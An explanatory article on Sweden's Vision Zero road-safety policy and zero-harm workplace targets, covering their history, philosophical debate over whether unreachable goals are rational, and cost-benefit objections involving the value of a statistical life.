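# Vision Zero and zero-harm targets in road and workplace safety

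## What zero goals are and where they are used

A zero goal is a stated aim to eliminate a particular kind of harm. The best-known example is Vision Zero, the road safety policy that Sweden's parliament adopted in October 1997, whose long-term aim is that no one dies or is seriously injured in road traffic. Many companies and some governments pursue a similar aim for accidents at work, under names such as "zero harm" and "zero accident vision". Supporters argue that a zero goal obliges the people in charge of a road or a factory to remove dangers they would otherwise tolerate. Critics argue that it wastes money, or that it encourages people to hide injuries when their managers are held accountable for the figures.

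Zero goals differ in whether anyone has to reach zero by a given time. A zero vision is a direction and a moral commitment, without a deadline. A zero target requires a company, a site or an authority to reach zero within a set period, and others judge it on the result. An interim target is a numerical reduction to achieve by a set date as a step towards zero, such as halving deaths in eleven years. Sweden's road policy combines a zero vision with interim targets, while some workplace programmes set zero as the target for the year.

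### The Swedish goal

In 1982 the Swedish parliament resolved that the number of people killed and injured in traffic should fall continuously, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1993. Claes Tingvall proposed making zero the end point soon after he became director of traffic safety at the Swedish National Road Administration. In *Vision Zero*, a 2023 memoir of the policy's beginnings, he describes a meeting on 26 January 1995 at which the infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, asked what Sweden's long-term target for road deaths should be. He answered "Zero". Road administrations of the time weighed safety against mobility and economic benefit, and that evening the director general told him that a director of traffic safety who talked about zero could not expect to keep the job for long. But Uusmann, whose background was partly in occupational health and safety, wanted to hear more.

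The ministry set out the reasoning in a memorandum, and *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997) includes an extract in English. The memorandum presents zero as the logical end of the old policy, because if deaths and injuries must fall every year, there will ultimately be none. The government adopted this view in its 1997 bill. The wording that parliament approved appears in a later official inquiry, SOU's *Ett gemensamt ansvar för trafiksäkerheten* ("A shared responsibility for road safety", 2000). The long-term goal is that no one shall die or suffer serious injury as a result of accidents in the road transport system, and the design and function of that system shall adapt to the demands that follow from this. Tingvall remembers all parties voting in favour, while *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, by the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket),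 refers to a large majority.

Only deaths and serious injuries count towards the goal. The ministry accepted that crashes causing dented cars and bruises would continue, even at great cost to insurers and the state, so long as they did no lasting damage to health. The memorandum describes serious injury as chronic health impairment, and Trafikverket's *This is Vision Zero* describes it as lifelong injury. Both are narrower than the category of "severely injured" people that the Swedish police had long recorded. The choice of measure affects how a road authority judges roundabouts, for example. Drivers still collide in them, but at low speeds and shallow angles, so the authority may see little gain if it counts crashes but a large one if it counts deaths.

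Sweden's zero goal has no deadline. Belin and colleagues called it neither possible nor particularly meaningful to determine when the country would reach zero, or at what cost. They expected the goal to change the question from what the authorities can do to what they must do. Interim targets did have dates. In June 1998 parliament extended the zero vision to all modes of transport and decided that road deaths should fall by at least 50% between 1996 and 2007. The government added an earlier target of at most 400 deaths in 2000, which the parliamentary transport committee (Trafikutskottet) reported in *Trafiksäkerhet m.m*. Parliament set no numerical target for serious injuries in 1998 because, as the SOU inquiry explains, no one had yet settled what counted as a serious injury.

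Finally, the goal rests on the assumption that people will make mistakes. Belin and colleagues compared the roads with other forms of transport, whose operators had long worked on the premise that accidents causing serious injury must not happen. In Sweden in the early 1990s, the death rate per billion kilometres travelled was 5.8 for car drivers, 44.6 for pedestrians, 0.07 for train passengers and zero for commercial airline passengers. Railways and airlines employ professionals and use technical systems to catch their mistakes. Roads, by contrast, were safe only if everyone on them behaved sensibly all the time, and one wrong decision could kill several people.

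From this the ministry derived the rule that the violence a human body can tolerate without death or serious injury should be the basic parameter in designing the road system. Belin and colleagues explained the rule with two curves. One shows how often crashes of each degree of violence occur, with many mild ones and few severe ones. The other shows how the risk of lasting injury rises with the violence of the crash. The safety problem lies where the curves overlap, among crashes violent enough to cause lasting injury or death. A road authority can shrink the overlap by making crashes rarer or less violent, chiefly through lower speeds, and by improving what protects people in a crash, such as seat belts and car bodies. Rescue services and medical care are the last resort for people whom neither kind of measure has protected. The speeds a body can survive therefore determine the speed limit,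 and a country that wants faster traffic must first build safer roads and cars.

### Who is responsible

Until 1997, Swedish law placed nearly all responsibility for road safety on road users. The Road Traffic Ordinance required everyone on the road to show the attention and caution that the circumstances demanded, but it put no corresponding duty on road designers. Accident investigations seemed to justify this, since they attributed up to about 95% of crashes to the behaviour of road users. If drivers cause crashes, the obvious remedies are training, licensing, information campaigns and police checks.

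Roger Johansson, who worked on the policy with Tingvall, later accepted the 95% but drew the opposite conclusion, writing that on the Vision Zero philosophy 95% of the solutions lie in changing roads, streets or vehicles. The second figure is a statement of principle, not a count, but the two do not contradict each other, because a crash rarely has a single cause. Suppose a drunken man drives off a bend and dies against a tree. His drinking contributed to his death, and so did the tree and a car he could start while drunk. An authority that wants fewer such deaths can look for the cause it is best able to change, and trees and cars are usually easier to change than drinking habits.

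The memorandum divided the responsibility by three rules:

1. System designers are always ultimately responsible for the design, operation and use of the road system, and thereby for its level of safety.
2. Road users are responsible for following the rules that the system designers set.
3. If road users fail to follow those rules, through lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if injuries occur, the system designers must take whatever further steps are necessary to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

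The third rule departs furthest from the older view. A driver who speeds still breaks the law, but even after the driver is convicted, the road authority must now ask how the road or the car allowed the offence to result in a death. This rule was also the most disputed. Tingvall recalls that before the memorandum came out, the sentence stating the rule was in the text on some days and not on others.

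"System designers" is a broad term. In the 1997 bill, the government used it for the public and private bodies that design and run roads, vehicles and transport services, and for those responsible for supporting systems such as traffic rules, driver education, policing, rescue and rehabilitation. The SOU inquiry tried to define the term more precisely, but its definition still covers almost anyone whose work affects the roadside. It includes a firm that places an electrical cabinet next to the carriageway, because the cabinet's shape and position affect what happens to a car that hits it. It also includes anyone who decides to decorate the roadside with sculptures or trees. *Nystart för nollvisionen*, the government's later relaunch of the policy, adds legislators.

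A duty spread over so many parties is hard to enforce, and in 1997 it was only a principle, without legal force. The SOU inquiry observed that public authorities had at least a kind of moral obligation to pursue parliament's goals, while private companies only had to obey existing regulations. It proposed extending the obligation to business through systematic quality work, and considered legal sanctions unnecessary. *Nollvisionen*, a study of the years 1997 to 2009, follows the attempt to turn the principle into formal legal responsibility. Its subtitle describes a policy innovation that meets resistance but perhaps wins in the end.

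### Zero harm at work

The road policy was modelled on workplace safety. Tingvall defended his answer to the minister by pointing out that an employer may not trade employees' lives for profit, and he asked why a road provider should have more freedom. Workplace programmes have since borrowed the name "Vision Zero". OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, defines the zero accident vision as a philosophy that nobody should be injured in an accident, and describes it as a mindset more than a numerical target. Its central belief is that all accidents are preventable. This is a broader claim than that of the Swedish road policy, which allows for accidents but aims to prevent deaths in them.

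Programmes differ in what they aim to reduce to zero. Some count only deaths, while others count injuries, accidents or incidents, and an "incident" can be a near miss in which nobody was hurt. Taken literally, some of these goals are much harder to meet than others. A building site might go for years without a death, but a week without any incident would be remarkable. In practice, a company's choice of phrase mostly follows the conventions of its country or industry and is a poor guide to how it runs its safety work.

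Japan adopted a zero goal early, in 1973, when the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association began a government-sponsored Zero-Accident Total Participation Campaign. Its "zero" covered occupational illness and traffic accidents at work as well as injuries on the site. The campaign drew on the industrial quality movement and was reportedly inspired by an American programme for federal workplaces called "Zero in on Safety", in which "zero in on" seems to have meant only "concentrate on". Some writers trace all zero goals in safety to Zero Defects, an American campaign of the 1960s that asked workers to pledge error-free work, but no one appears to have documented this link.

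The construction industry led the move to zero goals in the United States. The Construction Industry Institute, a research body, started a project on "zero accidents techniques" in 1989 and launched a zero injury target in 1993. The programme focused heavily on workers' conduct. For example, a worker who tested positive for drugs was barred from the site for 60 days. The chief executive of Bechtel, one of the country's largest builders, said that accidents happen mainly because someone behaves unsafely, so correcting behaviour is the only way to reach zero. Sweden gave up a similar view of road crashes in 1997. However, Bechtel also authorised every employee to stop work that looked unsafe.

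"Zero harm" became the standard phrase in Australia after an agreement between employers and trade unions in 2002, and companies there now advertise for zero harm managers. Finnish workplaces founded a voluntary forum in 2003 to learn from one another's accidents, and by 2020 its 440 member workplaces employed 16% of the country's workforce. The Swedish government brought the idea back to working life in 2016 with a strategy centred on fatal accidents, under which no one should have to die because of their job. The European Union's safety strategy for 2021 to 2027 also applies Vision Zero to work-related deaths. According to OSHwiki, about 11,000 organisations in more than 80 countries were taking part in 2021 in a Vision Zero campaign run by the International Social Security Association, a worldwide body of social insurers.

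In 2000, Norway and Denmark followed Sweden in adopting Vision Zero for road safety. The Australian state of Victoria adopted the substance of the policy under the milder name "Safe System", after the head of its road authority took an immediate dislike to "Vision Zero". In 2014, New York became the first American city to adopt the policy. Sweden has also set zero goals for suicide (2007) and for deaths and serious injuries in fires (2010).

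### Three uses of "zero"

The word "zero" is used in different ways in these programmes. It can be a moral statement. According to the Swedish memorandum, "It can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" on the roads. The statement is forceful because any other number is difficult to defend. Tingvall and his colleagues liked to ask audiences how many child deaths a year would be acceptable. Emmitt Nelson, who chaired the American construction industry's task force on zero accidents, made the same point with an invented company of 100 employees that had five serious injuries in one year and aimed for two in the next. He argued that on the first working day of January, every employee could conclude that an injury to themselves would be within the plan.

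As a design principle, zero gives engineers a standard to build to. A road authority that follows the rule of keeping crash forces within what the human body can tolerate can judge a junction by whether an ordinary mistake there could kill someone. It can do this before anyone has died there, without counting last year's deaths. The principle applies to system designers, and road users need not know that the goal exists.

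Zero can also be a target by which people are judged. Some Australian companies reason that a site that can go one day without an injury can go 365, so they set zero as the target for the year. Site managers and their crews are then accountable for meeting it, and a single injury means failure. A programme can shift from one use of zero to another without changing its slogan, but evidence about one use does not automatically apply to the others. For example, evidence that median barriers prevent head-on collisions supports zero as a design principle, but it does not show that a foreman who is judged against a zero-injury target runs a safer site.

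People tend to overvalue eliminating one risk entirely compared with reducing a bigger risk by more, a pattern psychologists call zero-risk bias. In all three uses, a zero goal may therefore lead people to spend money on removing the last small part of one risk while larger risks remain.

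## When a goal that cannot be reached is still rational

When the Swedish government circulated its Vision Zero memorandum for comment, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby replied that the goal was unrealistic because it would take too much money and administration. Critics have repeated the complaint ever since. It draws support from a rule many managers learn, that goals should be "SMART": specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound. Vision Zero has no date, and a country with millions of drivers may never go a year without a death on its roads, so it fails two of the five requirements. Whether that makes the goal irrational depends on why people set goals.

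### Four criteria for a rational goal

Philosophers often call an action rational if it helps the agent achieve her goals, and take the goals themselves as given. On that view no goal is irrational, except perhaps one that contradicts another. In *When is a goal rational?*, Edvardsson and Hansson (2005) argue that goals can be judged by whether they work. People normally set a goal because they want to bring something about and expect that having the goal will help. A goal that does help is "achievement-inducing", and therefore rational.

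A goal can help one person keep their plans consistent over time, or help several people coordinate. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), named Edvardsson in the earlier paper, gives an example of each in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* A philosopher who has decided to submit a paper on Thursday no longer seriously considers spending the week climbing in the mountains. French and German soldiers in the First World War all wanted to eat undisturbed, so both sides served meals at the same time and fitted the fighting around them.

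Edvardsson and Hansson named four criteria for goals of this kind: precision, evaluability, approachability and motivity, by which they meant the power to motivate.

A goal can be precise about direction, extent and time. Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, gives "Achieve a better society" as an example of a goal too vague to act on. "Fewer people should die on the roads" has a direction. "Nobody should die on the roads" adds an extent. "Road deaths should fall by 5% a year between 2020 and 2030" adds a time, so an official can work out that deaths in 2030 should be about 60% of the 2020 figure.

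A goal is evaluable if people can find out how close they are to it. Rosencrantz's example of a goal that is not evaluable is cutting pollution to a level too low to measure accurately. People who know how close they are to a goal can correct what they are doing, revise the goal if it has turned out too easy or too hard, and hold someone to account.

A goal is approachable if people can get closer to it, even if they never reach it. Another of Rosencrantz's examples, "Design a transport system that is safer than itself", is not approachable at all, because no design comes nearer to it than any other.

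Motivity concerns whether the people who must act want to do so. Suppose Sweden could aim either to have the fewest road deaths in the European Union or to cut its own deaths by 15% in five years. Both goals are precise, but the first may motivate people more because it involves a competition, though this is a guess that only an experiment could confirm.

Goals meet these criteria to different degrees, and a gain on one can mean a loss on another, since precise goals are often less motivating than vague ones. The only ranking rule Rosencrantz accepts is that one goal is at least as rational as another if it does at least as well on all four criteria. He sees no obvious way to compare a precise goal with a vaguer but more motivating one.

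### Getting closer without arriving

The SMART rule requires goals to be attainable, while Edvardsson and Hansson require only that people can approach them. The weaker requirement follows from the purpose of setting goals. If a country adopts a goal of zero road deaths and deaths fall from 500 to 200 as a result, adopting the goal helped even though the country didn't reach it. Rosencrantz compares zero with political ideals such as liberty and justice, which may be just as unrealistic but still guide what people do over long periods.

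This defence works only where partial progress has value. An engineer who knows she can never finish a bridge should not start it, because a bridge that spans nine tenths of a river is useless. Road deaths are different, because preventing one death is worthwhile whether or not anyone prevents the next. A zero target that a building site either passes or fails is more like the bridge. A manager whose bonus depends on a year without injuries loses it whether there is one injury or ten. The defence therefore supports an unreachable zero target much less than it supports an unreachable zero vision.

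### Vision Zero against the criteria

Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, compared the Swedish goal with a list of criteria for rational goal-setting and concluded that it is not irrational. Rosencrantz reached the same conclusion a year earlier in his own paper, which goes through the four criteria in turn.

Vision Zero is precise about the direction and extent of change, since deaths and serious injuries should fall to zero, but it sets no deadline. As Rosencrantz remarks, it will therefore never be too late to achieve it. A government that misses an interim target can announce an easier one without contradicting the vision, and he saw a danger that this could lead to stagnation.

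Officials can evaluate progress by counting deaths and serious injuries, but only as long as the two figures move in the same direction. In Sweden in the years after 1997, deaths fell while serious injuries stayed near their earlier level or, for a long time, well above it. Whether the country came closer to its goal depends on how much a death weighs relative to a serious injury. If deaths fall by 100 a year and serious injuries rise by 1,000, the country has moved towards zero if one death weighs as much as 20 serious injuries, but away from it if one death weighs as much as five. Economists can estimate such a weight, for example from what people would pay to avoid each outcome, but the Swedish goal does not include one.

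Defining "serious injury" adds to the difficulty. In a 1999 paper on whether Vision Zero would suit the Australian state of Victoria, Tingvall and Haworth counted an injury as serious if the victim does not physically recover within a certain time. An authority that adopts this definition must decide how long to allow, then wait that long before it can count last year's serious injuries. Allowing more time also reduces the number recorded without making the roads any safer.

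Rosencrantz had the least difficulty with approachability, because there are clearly many ways to make roads safer. On motivation, he cited research suggesting that people give up on a goal when they are too far from reaching it, but he left open whether this applies to Vision Zero. He still concluded that Vision Zero apparently meets all four criteria, at least minimally, and is therefore achievement-inducing.

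That conclusion goes further than his argument allows. He left one of the four criteria unsettled, and he had introduced them as things a goal needs in order to guide action, so a goal could meet all four and still change nothing. But his analysis supports the more modest claim that critics cannot show Vision Zero to be irrational just by showing that Sweden will never reach it.

### What interim targets repair

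Interim targets remedy several of these weaknesses. The Swedish parliament, for example, set limits of 220 deaths and 4,100 serious injuries for 2020. Because the limits apply to a particular year, anyone can check whether the country met them. To set a limit on serious injuries, officials must also decide which injuries count. Because deaths and injuries have separate limits, officials need to weigh injuries against deaths only if the country meets one limit and misses the other. Edvardsson Björnberg recommends, in general terms, combining a visionary goal to motivate people with precise sub-goals to guide them.

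A target with a deadline has to be attainable in a way that a vision does not, because nobody can get any closer to it once the deadline has passed. In his 2012 doctoral thesis, Belin examined three road safety targets that Sweden had adopted. All three were specific, measurable and time-bound, but he judged the 1996 and 1998 targets more or less unrealistic given the historical trend.

A sub-goal can also be met without advancing the goal it was meant to serve. Edvardsson Björnberg imagines a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes. It therefore sets out to raise the percentage of sex crimes it solves, and to do that, it removes from its list any sex crime still unsolved after three weeks. The percentage rises, but the police have not solved any more crimes. A road authority could similarly lower its count of serious injuries by narrowing its definition of a serious injury.

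### Four objections to utopian goals

In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) discusses four objections to goals that nobody expects to reach: that they are too imprecise to guide action, too far-reaching to guide it, counterproductive, and morally objectionable. She defends such goals cautiously, trying to weaken each objection. She and her colleagues have since developed these replies in their work on Vision Zero.

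A goal can be distant without being vague, though many utopian goals are vague. "Nobody should die on the roads" is much harder to achieve than "Road safety should improve", but much more exact. How much precision people need also depends on what they know, so an engineer who understands why people die at a junction can work from a looser goal than a newcomer can. The objection that the goal is vague has more force when it concerns how to put the vision into practice. Elvebakk and Steiro's 2009 study of Norway's version of Vision Zero found that some of those involved concentrated on its ethics and others on practical measures, and that they were fairly free to interpret it as they liked, which a less ambitious number would not have prevented.

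People may know the next steps toward a goal without knowing the last ones, which weakens the objection that a goal is too far-reaching if they cannot work out how to reach it. A road authority can put up a median barrier this year even if no one knows how to prevent the final ten deaths. People who agree that a goal is out of reach can still disagree about whether to pursue it. Roos and Nyberg interviewed 20 Swedish municipal politicians for a 2005 report and found that most of them considered Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few thought it pointless to have a vision that no one could achieve, while others held that it was still the only morally acceptable goal.

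If zero goals are counterproductive, as some critics argue, they fail Edvardsson and Hansson's basic test, because a rational goal cannot make its own achievement less likely. An economic version of this objection is that money spent pursuing zero could save more lives elsewhere. Long, a critic of zero harm in mining and construction, argued in 2012 that unachievable goals cause frustration and cynicism, which reduce effort. Defenders reply that in psychological experiments harder goals usually produce more effort, up to a point. Interim targets may also help by giving people something nearer to aim at. Finding out whether zero is hard enough to make people give up takes evidence as well as reasoning, and the answer may be different for a national road authority and a crew of scaffolders.

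The moral objection is partly about what people might do in the name of the goal, such as the surveillance and control of drivers that Rosencrantz mentions. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and road safety policy*, warns that authorities who place life and health above everything else may come to think that the end justifies the means. This worry assumes that the goal strongly influences what people do, so it is hard to combine with the complaint that utopian goals guide no one. Rosencrantz points out that such measures do not follow from Vision Zero itself, and a parliament can adopt the goal and still forbid them. There is also a moral case against lowering some goals. Abolitionists who aimed only to halve the number of slaves would have abandoned the principle that nobody may own another person.

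### Does a target of two permit two injuries?

Some advocates of zero think any other target is wrong. Nelson argued that all 100 employees of his invented company, which had a target of two serious injuries, would think it acceptable to have one. *How to Create a Zero Injury Culture*, a paper from the National Academy of Construction in the United States, also equates a goal above zero with management's acceptance of risky behaviour and the resulting injuries.

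The argument is mistaken because an owner who aims for two injuries is estimating how much the company can improve in a year, not permitting anyone to get hurt. If a hospital plans to reduce infections from 50 to 40, its nurses do not conclude that they may skip washing their hands. Even if the owner did regard two injuries as acceptable, it would not follow that each of the 100 employees could have one. Employees also have stronger reasons to avoid injury than the company's annual plan.

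Nelson's argument, if right, would also count against Sweden's interim targets, since a limit of 220 deaths would amount to permission for 220 deaths. Swedish policy avoids this because the authorities treat the limit as a step they hope to reach by a certain year and still call only zero deaths acceptable. An employer could likewise aim for at most two injuries this year and still investigate each one as a failure.

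Nelson's argument is stronger where a company rewards managers for meeting the target. A manager who has had one injury by November, with a limit of two, can have another and still meet the target, so she may relax. A target of zero removes this slack, but only until the first injury. If a worker breaks an arm on 10 January, the site has missed its target for the year, and the target gives the manager no reason to prevent a second injury. A limit of two would still give her a reason. Which effect is stronger in practice is an empirical question.

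### Wanting zero and wanting as few as possible

Elvebakk doubts that aiming for zero makes much difference. In her view, wanting to eliminate serious accidents is not necessarily very different from wanting to reduce them as much as possible, because "either way, the best one can do is one's best".

When the budget and the list of projects are fixed, aiming for zero deaths leads to the same choices as aiming for as few deaths as possible. Suppose a road authority has 100 million kronor to spend. A median barrier would cost 60 million and prevent four deaths a year, a group of roundabouts would cost 40 million and prevent three, and new lighting would cost 50 million and prevent two. Officials with either goal would choose the barrier and the roundabouts, which together would prevent seven deaths a year.

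Suppose that some years later the authority has completed every project on its list, and ten people a year still die on its roads. The official who wanted as few deaths as possible can say that she has succeeded, since nobody knows how to prevent the remaining deaths. Her colleague who wants zero has not succeeded, so he has a reason to pay for research or to press carmakers for a device that does not yet exist.

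Elvebakk could answer that anyone who sincerely wants as few deaths as possible will also try to extend what is possible. That is a fair reply, and the main difference left is whether officials regard the remaining deaths as normal. She recognises this as the point of the Swedish goal, which is that deaths should be so rare that each one prompts the authorities to act at once. But she is less interested in Vision Zero's ambition than in the reasoning behind it, especially the responsibility it gives the authorities.

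A pass-or-fail target of zero deaths can conflict with the goal of minimising deaths. For example, a company might have two ways to run a plant. Under the first, one worker dies every year. Under the second, each year carries a 10% chance of an explosion that kills 20 people, and otherwise nobody dies. The second kills two people a year on average, so a manager who wants as few deaths as possible will choose the first. A manager who must report zero deaths this year will choose the second, because it has a 90% chance of success and the first has none. The example is artificial, but it shows that a zero target can favour the more dangerous option when the danger comes from rare disasters.

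Conceptual argument can reveal a conflict of this kind and show that a goal need not be attainable to be rational. But to find out whether officials who want zero deaths press carmakers harder than officials who want as few deaths as possible, or whether a building crew keeps trying after the first injury of the year, researchers have to compare people and organisations that have different goals but are otherwise alike.

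## Refusing to trade lives against money

No country can afford every measure that would save a life on its roads, so each has to choose among them. Before 1997, Swedish planners relied heavily on cost-benefit analysis, which expresses a measure's costs and benefits in money and compares them. Vision Zero was partly a reaction against this method. Its supporters thought it wrong to weigh deaths against shorter journeys. Critics answered that an authority that refuses to make such comparisons will spend its money badly, and more people may die as a result.

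### The value of a statistical life

To include safety in a cost-benefit analysis, economists need a monetary value for each death that a measure prevents. They base it on how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, rather than on what any particular person's life is worth.

Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying at a dangerous junction this year, and that each would pay 50 dollars to remove the risk. On average, one of them would die if the risk remained. Together they would pay 100,000 × 50 dollars, or 5 million dollars, to prevent that one death. This sum is the value of a statistical life. It also equals one person's payment divided by the reduction in that person's risk (50 ÷ 0.00001 = 5,000,000).

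The 5 million dollar value in the example applies to small risks spread over many people, when no one knows who would have died, and doesn't mean that anyone has agreed to die for that amount. People think differently once they know who is in danger. Elvebakk notes that societies typically spend more on rescuing trapped miners than on preventing similar accidents, even if further accidents are statistically inevitable.

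The US Department of Transportation has published guidance on the value of a statistical life since 1993, and adjusts the value each year for inflation and real income growth. It is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $12.5 million for 2022 (Acharya 2024). In Sweden, Trafikverket raised its value from 24 million to 40.5 million kronor (about 3.9 million euros) in 2018 (The Local, *Sweden's traffic regulator increases 'value' of road safety*, 2018). It revised its safety values again in 2024 and moved all its prices to the 2019 level (Trafikverket, *Hur 2024 års förutsättningar påverkar de samhällsekonomiska kalkylresultaten*). The latest update changed only a few values, none of them for accidents (Broberg 2026, *ASEK 8.1*). The 40.5 million kronor figure therefore only approximates the current Swedish value. The American value is about three times as high, though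 some of the gap reflects the seven years between the two figures.

All such values are uncertain. SIKA (2002), then the Swedish government's institute for transport analysis, attributed much of the uncertainty to the difficulty of the question. People struggle to grasp a reduction in an already tiny risk of death, let alone say what it is worth to them. Suppose the same people would pay 50 dollars to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and also 50 dollars to remove a risk of 2 in 100,000. The first answer implies a value of 5 million dollars per death prevented, and the second implies 2.5 million.

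### How the value decides what to build

A median barrier on a hypothetical stretch of Swedish road would cost 70 million kronor and prevent one death every ten years. If each prevented death is valued at 40.5 million kronor, the barrier's benefit is 4.05 million a year. Trafikverket usually counts a road's benefits over 60 years and discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year, according to Trafikutskottet's *Samhällsekonomiska analyser för planering av väg- och järnvägsinvesteringar* (2026), a parliamentary study of how the state appraises roads and railways. At that rate, a death prevented in 30 years counts for about 36% of a death prevented today, and the barrier's benefits over 60 years have a present value of about 101 million kronor.

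The barrier is therefore worth 31 million more than it costs. Swedish planners divide this surplus by the cost to get the net present value ratio, which here is 0.44. A ratio above zero means the project is worth more than it costs, and a higher ratio means a larger gain per krona spent. The example leaves out injuries, maintenance and travel time, and assumes the value of preventing a death stays constant.

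With the old value of 24 million kronor, the benefits would be worth only about 60 million and the barrier would fail the cost-benefit test. But with a discount rate of 2% instead of 3.5%, it would pass even at the old value. According to Trafikutskottet, many researchers prefer a lower or declining rate, while others argue for a higher one because the benefits of roads are risky. The choice of rate is thought to affect the size of the benefits more than it affects how projects rank.

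The main benefit of most transport projects is shorter travel time rather than saved lives. Trafikutskottet puts time savings at 60–80% of the benefits that analysts quantify. If travellers value an hour at 100 kronor, for example, analysts would value preventing one death as highly as saving 405,000 hours of travel. A new road that saves 20,000 commuters five minutes each working day would save that many hours in about a year.

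### The rule against exchange

In their 1999 paper, Tingvall and Haworth rejected trading lives against money. Their rule was that "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society."

One reason for refusing to trade lives against money is that the benefits go to people other than those who die. Elvebakk, though critical of Vision Zero, describes how a fairly small number of people bear the deaths and injuries so that everyone else can travel conveniently. The time saved does nothing for the person who dies, even if enough five-minute savings add up to outweigh the death. Supporters of Vision Zero also see a double standard in tolerating deaths on the roads but not on airlines or railways.

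The rule affects speed limits. A cost-benefit analyst would lower the limit until the time lost through a further reduction outweighed the deaths, injuries and other costs it prevented. Under Vision Zero, the limit should be lower still if that makes the road safer.

Taken literally, the rule amounts to what the philosopher Jonathan Glover described as a "no trade-off view" of human life, on which a piece of life-saving equipment is preferable to any amount of better housing or schools. Very few people would want to live under a government that followed this view. The ordinary belief that killing is wrong doesn't imply it either. Elvebakk points to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is always wrong to do harm intentionally to achieve a good result, but that it may be permissible to do something good while foreseeing that harm will follow. Someone who accepts this doctrine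 can build a useful road knowing that people will probably die on it.

Tingvall himself allowed cost to be considered. In 1997 he wrote that society must always take an opportunity to save life, "provided that no other more cost-effective action would produce the same safety benefit". If a roundabout and a flyover would prevent the same number of deaths at a junction, the authority may build whichever is cheaper, and it doesn't need a value of a statistical life to choose between them.

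This condition applies only when two measures are equally safe. Suppose a roundabout would cost 40 million kronor and prevent three deaths, while a flyover would cost 200 million and prevent four. If no cheaper measure prevents four deaths, Tingvall's wording requires the flyover, even if the extra 160 million could have paid for four more roundabouts that would each prevent three deaths. An authority that cannot afford every worthwhile project needs a further rule for choosing among them.

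### Eleven lives or twenty

Suppose a government has 100 million to spend on saving lives. Its road authority can save ten lives at 5 million each, but every life after that costs 50 million. Its health service can save twenty lives at 5 million each.

| How the government spends 100 million | Lives saved on roads | Lives saved in health care | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pursue zero on the roads first | 11 | 0 | 11 |
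| Always buy the cheapest remaining life | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the government pursues zero road deaths first, it spends 50 million of its 100 million saving ten lives and the other 50 million saving one more. If it stops after ten and gives the rest to the health service, it saves ten patients instead of one road user. Spending the whole sum on health care would also save twenty people, since the cost per life is the same as for the first ten road users.

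The general rule is to move money to wherever the next life costs less to save, until the costs are equal or the cheaper opportunities run out. This does not require putting a price on life, because it compares lives with other lives. Even someone who considers every life priceless has reason to prefer saving twenty people to eleven. Zero-risk bias may make the mistake harder to notice, because the road authority can report that it is closer to zero deaths, while nobody knows which ten patients would have lived.

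The result depends on how freely the government can move the money between budgets. If the road authority cannot pass its last 50 million to the health service, spending it to save an eleventh life deprives no patient of treatment. The comparison also changes if the health service has already paid for its twenty cheap measures out of another budget.

Within a transport budget, the alternative to a safety measure is often a faster road or railway. Spending 50 million to save one life may then mean longer journeys for thousands of people, but no additional deaths in hospital. The allocation example is therefore a much stronger objection to a government that takes money from hospitals to pursue a zero target on the roads than to a transport authority that builds a safety barrier instead of a bypass.

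### Could pursuing zero increase total deaths?

Rune Elvik, a researcher at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, argued in 1999 that fully pursuing Vision Zero could increase total deaths, because money spent on preventing road deaths cannot be used to prevent other deaths. According to Elvebakk, Elvik found that preventing all serious traffic accidents would probably cost so much that mortality would rise elsewhere, for example in hospitals, and that this increase could exceed the number of lives saved on the roads.

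Spending more to prevent road deaths can raise total deaths if it takes money from other life-saving spending. Let *c* be the cost of preventing one more road death, *h* the amount of other spending that saves one life, and *s* the share of the road money that would otherwise have gone to that other spending. Preventing one road death then leads to *sc/h* deaths elsewhere, so total deaths rise if *sc/h* is greater than one.

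In the allocation example, saving an eleventh life on the roads costs 50 million, while saving a life in health care costs 5 million. If all the road money comes from health care, ten patients die for the one road user saved. If a tenth of it comes from health care, one patient dies and total deaths stay the same. If the share is smaller still, total deaths fall, even though the road measure costs ten times as much per life saved. The rest of the money might come from road projects that would only have shortened journeys, or from taxes. Taxes may also increase mortality, because they leave households with less to spend on food, housing and other things that affect health.

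Elvik's argument is weakest for cheap measures. If a country can prevent a road death for 5 million, the same as it costs to save a life in hospital, total deaths cannot rise under this formula even if all the money comes from health care. The argument is strongest for the last few deaths, because preventing them might require rebuilding thousands of quiet roads where a fatal crash happens once in several decades. The cost per life saved could rise without limit, so taking even a small share of the money from health care could cause more deaths than the rebuilding prevents.

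The argument therefore gives a government reason to stop spending at some point, but not to avoid spending altogether. It assumes that the government keeps spending however much it costs to save the next life, which no country has done. Elvebakk thinks the argument should be decisive for a utilitarian, who judges a policy by its total effect on welfare. On this view, she thinks, Vision Zero is less ethically sound than the alternatives. Her support is not fully independent, because Elvik managed the project for which she wrote her report and was responsible for its quality assurance.

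### Are some road deaths acceptable?

Elvik's objection concerns lives lost elsewhere, but Richard Allsop, a British transport researcher, argued in 2005 that "safety is for living: living is much more than just keeping safe". In his view, people may reasonably accept some risk of death on the roads for the sake of other things in life, such as seeing friends, getting to work and doing what they enjoy.

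Elvebakk compares driving with skiing, fishing and swimming, which kill people every year although few Norwegians call for tighter regulation of them. She also notes that 502 people died by suicide in Norway in 2003, compared with 280 in road traffic. Most people would think that number of suicides far from ideal without concluding that the government had acted unethically. Whether road deaths seem different depends partly on what roads are compared with. Supporters of Vision Zero compare them with airlines and factories, which trained professionals run and outsiders cannot freely enter. Roads are open to almost everyone, and people use them for their own purposes. Elvebakk regards the choice of comparison as partly political, because treating roads like an airline gives the authorities more responsibility but also more power over drivers.

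Defenders of Vision Zero reply that people who take risks rarely want the risk itself. A bungee jumper wants the thrill, and would choose a safer cord if the jump were otherwise the same. This is true, but it does not answer Allsop, because the jumper might refuse a safer cord that cost three times as much or made the jump less exciting. Safer roads also have drawbacks, such as lower speeds and higher taxes.

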